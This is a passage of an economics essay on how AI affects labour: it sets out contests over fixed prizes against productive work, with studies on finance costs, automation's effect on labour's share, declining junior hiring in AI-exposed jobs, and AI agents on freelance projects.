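The fixed pot and pay for relative skill affect who gains from a better machine, while exact scoring and easy copying affect how soon it arrives. A job can have one pair without the other. For example, machines may learn programming as quickly as they learned poker, but programmers as a group could still gain because the world can use more software.

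### Being first to know

Many contests reward people for knowing something slightly before everyone else. Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) showed that such knowledge can be very valuable to its owner but worthless to the community.

In a simplified example, everyone starts with a claim to 200 units of next year's corn if the year is good and 80 if it is bad. People can trade these claims in advance. A claim to one good-year unit costs 0.3 units of today's corn, while a claim to one bad-year unit costs 0.5 because corn is scarcer in a bad year.

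1. One person learns for certain that the year will be good. This person sells all 80 bad-year claims for 40 units of today's corn, and spends the 40 on 133 more good-year claims.
2. The good year arrives, and the person has 333 units instead of 200. The extra 133 come from the people who sold the claims.
3. Suppose instead that everyone had learned the news at once. Nobody would have wanted bad-year claims, the price of good-year claims would have risen to 0.5, and everyone would have ended up with 200 units, as if they had known nothing.

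The community would gain from the news if people could use it to produce more. In Hirshleifer's next example, each person can invest one unit of today's corn to get 2.5 more units in a good year or 2.5 more in a bad year, but not both. At market prices, the bad-year crop is worth 1.25 units of today's corn and the good-year crop only 0.75, so everyone invests for a bad year. If everyone learns that the year will be good, they all switch and each end up with 2.5 more units. But someone who alone knows the news still does best by investing for a bad year and selling the claim to that crop before others learn it is worthless.

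Private knowledge can still do some good. Someone who has traded on private news about crops can profit by publishing it, which moves prices and then changes what people plant. A trader who corrects a share price may likewise help investors put money into better companies. But the trader's profit has no fixed relation to the size of that benefit.

Hirshleifer's example of the mismatch is a horse race that costs $100 to stage. Knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. Each owner believes his horse is the fastest and expects to win $90 by betting on it. No owner would pay for the race alone, but several would share the cost, so together they spend $100 to learn something worth $5.

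Jack Hirshleifer distinguishes *foreknowledge*, which is learning early what everyone will soon see, from *discovery*, which is finding out something that would otherwise stay hidden. A program that predicts next week's earnings report provides foreknowledge, while one that finds a better alloy makes a discovery. A discoverer can also profit from other people's losses, for instance by betting against the makers of the old alloy. But discoverers often keep only a small part of the value they create, so society may spend too little on research and too much on races for foreknowledge.

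### A century of finance at about 2%

Finance mixes useful services with contests. Banks and funds move money from savers to borrowers and spread risks, and some of their staff also compete to trade ahead of one another. If better technology made the whole industry more efficient, its customers should be paying less.

Philippon (2014) tested this in *Has the U.S. Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?* by dividing the finance industry's income by the value of the assets it handles. Suppose savers lend $100 at 5% and borrowers pay 7%. The $2 difference pays the wages and profits of everyone in between, so the unit cost is 2%. Over about 130 years of American data, the cost stayed close to 2%. After Philippon adjusted for the extra work of serving riskier borrowers, the cost at the end of that period was higher than in the 1960s and about the same as around 1900, when clerks kept the records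 by hand.

The finance industry's income rose from 2% of the economy in 1870 to 6% in 1930, fell below 4% by 1950, and passed 8% after 2000, mostly because the industry handled more assets. But a computer does no more work to record a loan of $200,000 than one of $100,000, so charging a constant percentage of assets suggests that customers did not receive the savings. *Finance Productivity and Distribution*, a later update of the research, makes the same point and notes similar costs in Germany, Britain and France.

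An arms race is one possible explanation. Philippon wrote in a 2011 draft that more trading, whose value to society is hard to judge, seems to have cancelled out the gains from information technology. He also cites models in which firms overspend on expertise to avoid being outwitted and trading venues overspend on speed.

There are other explanations, including customers' willingness to pay for managers they trust. Robin Greenwood and David Scharfstein found that individual fund managers cut their fees, but savers moved money to more expensive managers, so the average fee stayed about the same. The unit cost also covers all of finance, including mortgages and insurance, so it doesn't show how much of the missing saving went into contests.

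Some savings did reach customers. Spreads on large companies' shares fell when computers began posting the quotes. It seems that technology used in contests like trading can make a particular service cheaper, but the industry as a whole can still absorb the gain by selling more expensive services or spending more on competition.

### Which occupations resemble the contests

Almost every job involves some contest and some production, so sorting occupations between the two is a matter of judgement. One way to do it is to ask what the public would lose if all the rivals in a field did half as much. If all advertisers bought half as many adverts, most companies would keep roughly the same customers, but many people would have nowhere to live if builders halved the number of houses they built.

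| Occupation | What rivals take from one another | What improves for everyone else | How soon results are clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Customers who would have bought another brand | People hear of products that suit them | Seconds to weeks online |
| Litigation | The sum in dispute | Clearer law, and fairer rulings | Months or years |
| Recruitment | A vacancy, or a sought-after candidate | People end up in jobs they do well | Weeks for a hire, much longer for performance |
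| Cybersecurity | Money, data and control of computers | Services that people can rely on | Seconds for a break-in, often never for a good defence |
| Care | Very little | Patients' health and comfort | Often slowly, and with no single score |
| Construction | Contracts | Homes, roads and repairs | Days for a wall, decades for its durability |
| Most manufacturing and farming | Some market share | More or cheaper goods | Usually quickly |

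Online advertising is probably the closest match. Companies compete for the same shoppers, see clicks immediately, and can easily copy adverts that work. If every company buys better software, each may end up with about the same share of customers as before. The platform that sells the advertising space still collects its fee, as a poker site does.

Like poker players, the two sides in a lawsuit compete for a sum that neither can enlarge. If both use AI to write longer filings, the ruling may be the same, and they may not spend less in total even if each page costs less to write, as in other contests for a fixed prize. But a lawyer's work can be much harder to automate than poker, because lawsuits give AI little quick feedback to learn from and courts restrict who may argue a case.

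Recruitment has a similar problem. Applicants can use language models to write applications, and employers can use them to sort the growing number they receive, but this doesn't create more vacancies. A better match between a worker and a job does create value, however, and an employer may learn within a year or so whether the match was good.

Cybersecurity is worse than a fixed-pot contest, because a victim often loses more than the attacker gains. A hospital whose records are locked by criminals may cancel operations and pay a ransom. Attackers can copy a successful method overnight. Defenders can also copy one another's fixes, and unlike poker players they have good reason to share them, since making one company's system safer usually doesn't hurt other companies.

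Carers, builders and most factory workers have little in common with poker players, because one worker can usually do better without another doing worse. If two carers improve, both their patients benefit. These jobs include some contests, such as bidding for a building contract, but they take up little of the working day. Many of the jobs also require someone to be physically present, which makes AI workers slower to copy because each extra one would need its own robot.

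### When machines take over tasks

For work that does enlarge the total, the question is how much of the increase workers receive. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a list of tasks, each done by people or machines. Making a shirt requires tasks such as design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales.

When a machine takes over a task, workers receive a smaller share of the income from production. This is the *displacement effect*. The machine also lowers costs, so the economy can produce more and needs more of the tasks that people still do, which is the *productivity effect*. New tasks for people add a *reinstatement effect*. Spreadsheet programs and databases, for instance, took over some clerical work and created work for people who design and analyse databases. The result for workers follows from one identity:

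**total pay = value added × workers' share of value added**

Value added is what producers earn from their sales after paying for materials and other bought-in supplies.

Suppose an economy has 1,000 workers and value added of $100 million a year, of which workers receive 60%, or $60,000 each on average. Machines then take over enough tasks to cut the workers' share to 50%. The table shows what happens to average pay if all 1,000 keep working and prices stay the same.

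| | Value added | Workers' share | Total pay | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | $100 million | 60% | $60 million | $60,000 |
| Machines slightly better than people | $105 million | 50% | $52.5 million | $52,500 |
| Machines much better than people | $130 million | 50% | $65 million | $65,000 |
| Machines slightly better, plus new tasks for people | $110 million | 55% | $60.5 million | $60,500 |
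| A contest over a fixed pot | $100 million | 50% | $50 million | $50,000 |

If workers' share of value added falls from 60% to 50%, value added has to grow by 20% to keep their total pay the same. In this example, machines that are slightly better than people raise value added by 5%, so pay falls by an eighth. Machines that are much better raise value added by about 30%, so pay rises by about 8%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the slightly better machines "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. In a contest for a fixed pot, value added cannot grow, so human players lose whatever the machines win.

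The identity gives total pay, but not how a change in it divides between wages and jobs. If employers kept paying $60,000 in the second row, they could afford only 875 workers.

Pay has sometimes risen during rapid automation. As American farmers adopted horse-powered reapers and harvesters, the workers' share of farm income fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870. Yet total demand for labour grew because new factory jobs appeared and work moved to industry, where workers received a larger share of income.

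In recent decades, new tasks appear to have offset less of the labour demand lost to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987 automation reduced American labour demand by 0.48% a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, they estimate that automation reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. They infer these effects from changes in workers' share of each industry's income that the prices of labour and capital can't explain, so anything else that lowered the share, such as companies gaining more power over prices, would look like automation.

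### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest warning sign in the labour market concerns people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees each month at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is now 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

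Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing them. The declines were largest where people tended to hand whole tasks to AI, while employment was steady or rising where they mainly used it to help with their own work.

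The link to AI is weaker than the 19% suggests. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points behind their employment in the least exposed fifth. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap halved to 9 points and was barely distinguishable from zero. Education may be the cause, or AI may affect occupations with many graduates more because language models are good at what colleges teach. Some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. The researchers describe their findings as early indicators that do not show cause.

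Young people have also faced a slower economy. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of their difficulties to the business cycle and to a mismatch between their skills and the jobs available. But the American gap persisted after Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for how sensitive each occupation was to rising interest rates.

### Firms with and without AI

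A more direct test is to compare firms or workers that use AI with similar ones that don't. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) did this in Denmark, linking a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and teachers, to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, chatbot use had no measurable effect on average earnings or hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects above 2%.

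Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. This suggests that something other than chatbots caused the fall there. However, about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where their employer did nothing to support it, so the difference in chatbot use between the two groups of workplaces was smaller than it might seem. The comparison would also miss any effect of AI on hiring at firms without it, if those firms stopped hiring because they expected to need fewer people.

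Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Where employers actively supported chatbots, about 17% had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking what the AI wrote, compared with 8% elsewhere. The reinstatement effect was therefore visible before pay changed. But the records end in December 2024, so they don't cover the much stronger systems that followed.

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found that a tool aimed at one kind of work had a substantial effect on hiring. The tool, GitHub Copilot, suggests and explains computer code. Firms that buy such tools early tend to be larger and were already hiring more, so simply comparing them with other firms would be misleading. Raymond and Dillon instead used the dates on which 5,414 firms were due to review their existing GitHub contracts. Firms had set these dates before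 Copilot existed, and buying the tool was easier during a review.

A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for a review, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers. Because the review changed the decision of only about one firm in five, the estimated effect on those firms is larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot cut technical hiring by 29% at the firms that bought it because of the review, from about 55 people a quarter to 39.

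Hiring of junior software engineers at these firms fell by roughly 40%. Hiring of experienced engineers held steady, though firms chose people with more experience and more advanced degrees. Review dates had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot's launch, or on the hiring of accountants afterwards, so a coincidence is unlikely. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

The total effect on jobs was still small. Firms with an average of 8,000 employees made 16 fewer hires a quarter and did not lay off more people. Technical hiring also fell at firms that never bought Copilot, and wider economic conditions account for at least half of the overall decline since 2022. The study helps to explain why the American payroll figures look worse than the Danish ones: AI reduced junior hiring in programming, and a general slowdown made the same pattern look larger.

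Elsewhere, juniors' share of the workforce can fall even while firms grow. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used job advertisements and employment records from 41 countries to compare foreign branches of companies that had adopted AI with similar branches of other companies. Junior staff made up a smaller share of employees at the adopters' branches, mainly because senior employment had grown. Total employment may have grown a little too.

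Results from individual firms can mislead in the same way as results from individual poker players. Suppose a firm adopts AI, wins customers from a rival and hires ten people, while the rival lays off twelve. Comparing the two firms would suggest that AI added 22 jobs, although together they employ two fewer people. Raymond and Dillon acknowledge this problem and note that the opposite error is possible, since applicants whom large firms turn away may find work at smaller ones.

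National job totals include both winners and losers, but they can't isolate AI's effect. A November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer American white-collar jobs than the 2005–19 trend implied (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Besides AI, the report's researchers point to higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026).

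### Freelance projects

Most of these studies describe the effects of AI that could not finish a whole project alone. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test whether AI agents can. The agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and their score is the share of results that people judge to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

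A client's decision can change abruptly as these scores rise. Suppose a professional charges $500 for a project, and a client can first spend $20 on an AI agent and $50 on checking its work. If the agent succeeds 2.5% of the time, trying it first and hiring the professional after a failure costs about $558 on average, so the client goes straight to the professional. If it succeeds 41.3% of the time, the average falls to about $364. In this example, trying the agent first saves money once it succeeds more than 14% of the time. Professionals then lose every project the agent completes, though lower costs may lead clients to order more projects.

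The index also weakens one reason to think the contests are special. Poker programs learned from exact scores, but people judged the work in the index, and the agents still improved about sixteenfold in 13 months. The lack of an exact score may therefore protect ordinary work from AI less than it once did.

Freelance projects are still easier to hand over to AI than most jobs, because they come with written instructions and end when the client accepts the result. An employee also has to work out what needs doing, remember what happened last month and deal with a customer who has changed their mind.

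### Floor traders and radiologists

People who expect widespread job losses can point to the trading floor, which faster rivals nearly emptied even though trading kept growing. Companies in ordinary industries face similar but weaker pressure when a competitor uses AI to cut its prices.

The recent slowdown in hiring fits this view. A firm can replace people without dismissing anyone if it stops hiring juniors and lets others leave. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. If that begins with fewer junior vacancies, the effect would be slow to appear in total employment.

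Radiology is the best-known evidence on the other side. Ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) points out that American hospitals now have more than 500 approved AI imaging products and a shortage of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, explain them to other doctors and take responsibility for the report. An ageing population has also increased the number of scans.

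A floor trader's job was largely one task, quoting good prices quickly. Poker, trading and betting are therefore a better guide to jobs built around one separable task than to jobs that combine many. They are a poor guide to total employment, because in poker nobody benefits when productivity rises. Customers can also value a person's presence for its own sake, as poker players do when they pay to sit at a live table.

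Junior programmers fall between the floor trader and the radiologist. Much of their work is writing well-defined pieces of code that a computer can test, the kind of work where Raymond and Dillon found the largest fall in hiring. But firms also hire juniors to train them into the experienced engineers they still want. Firms will have to start training people again unless AI takes over the experienced engineers' tasks before the juniors they aren't hiring today would have qualified.
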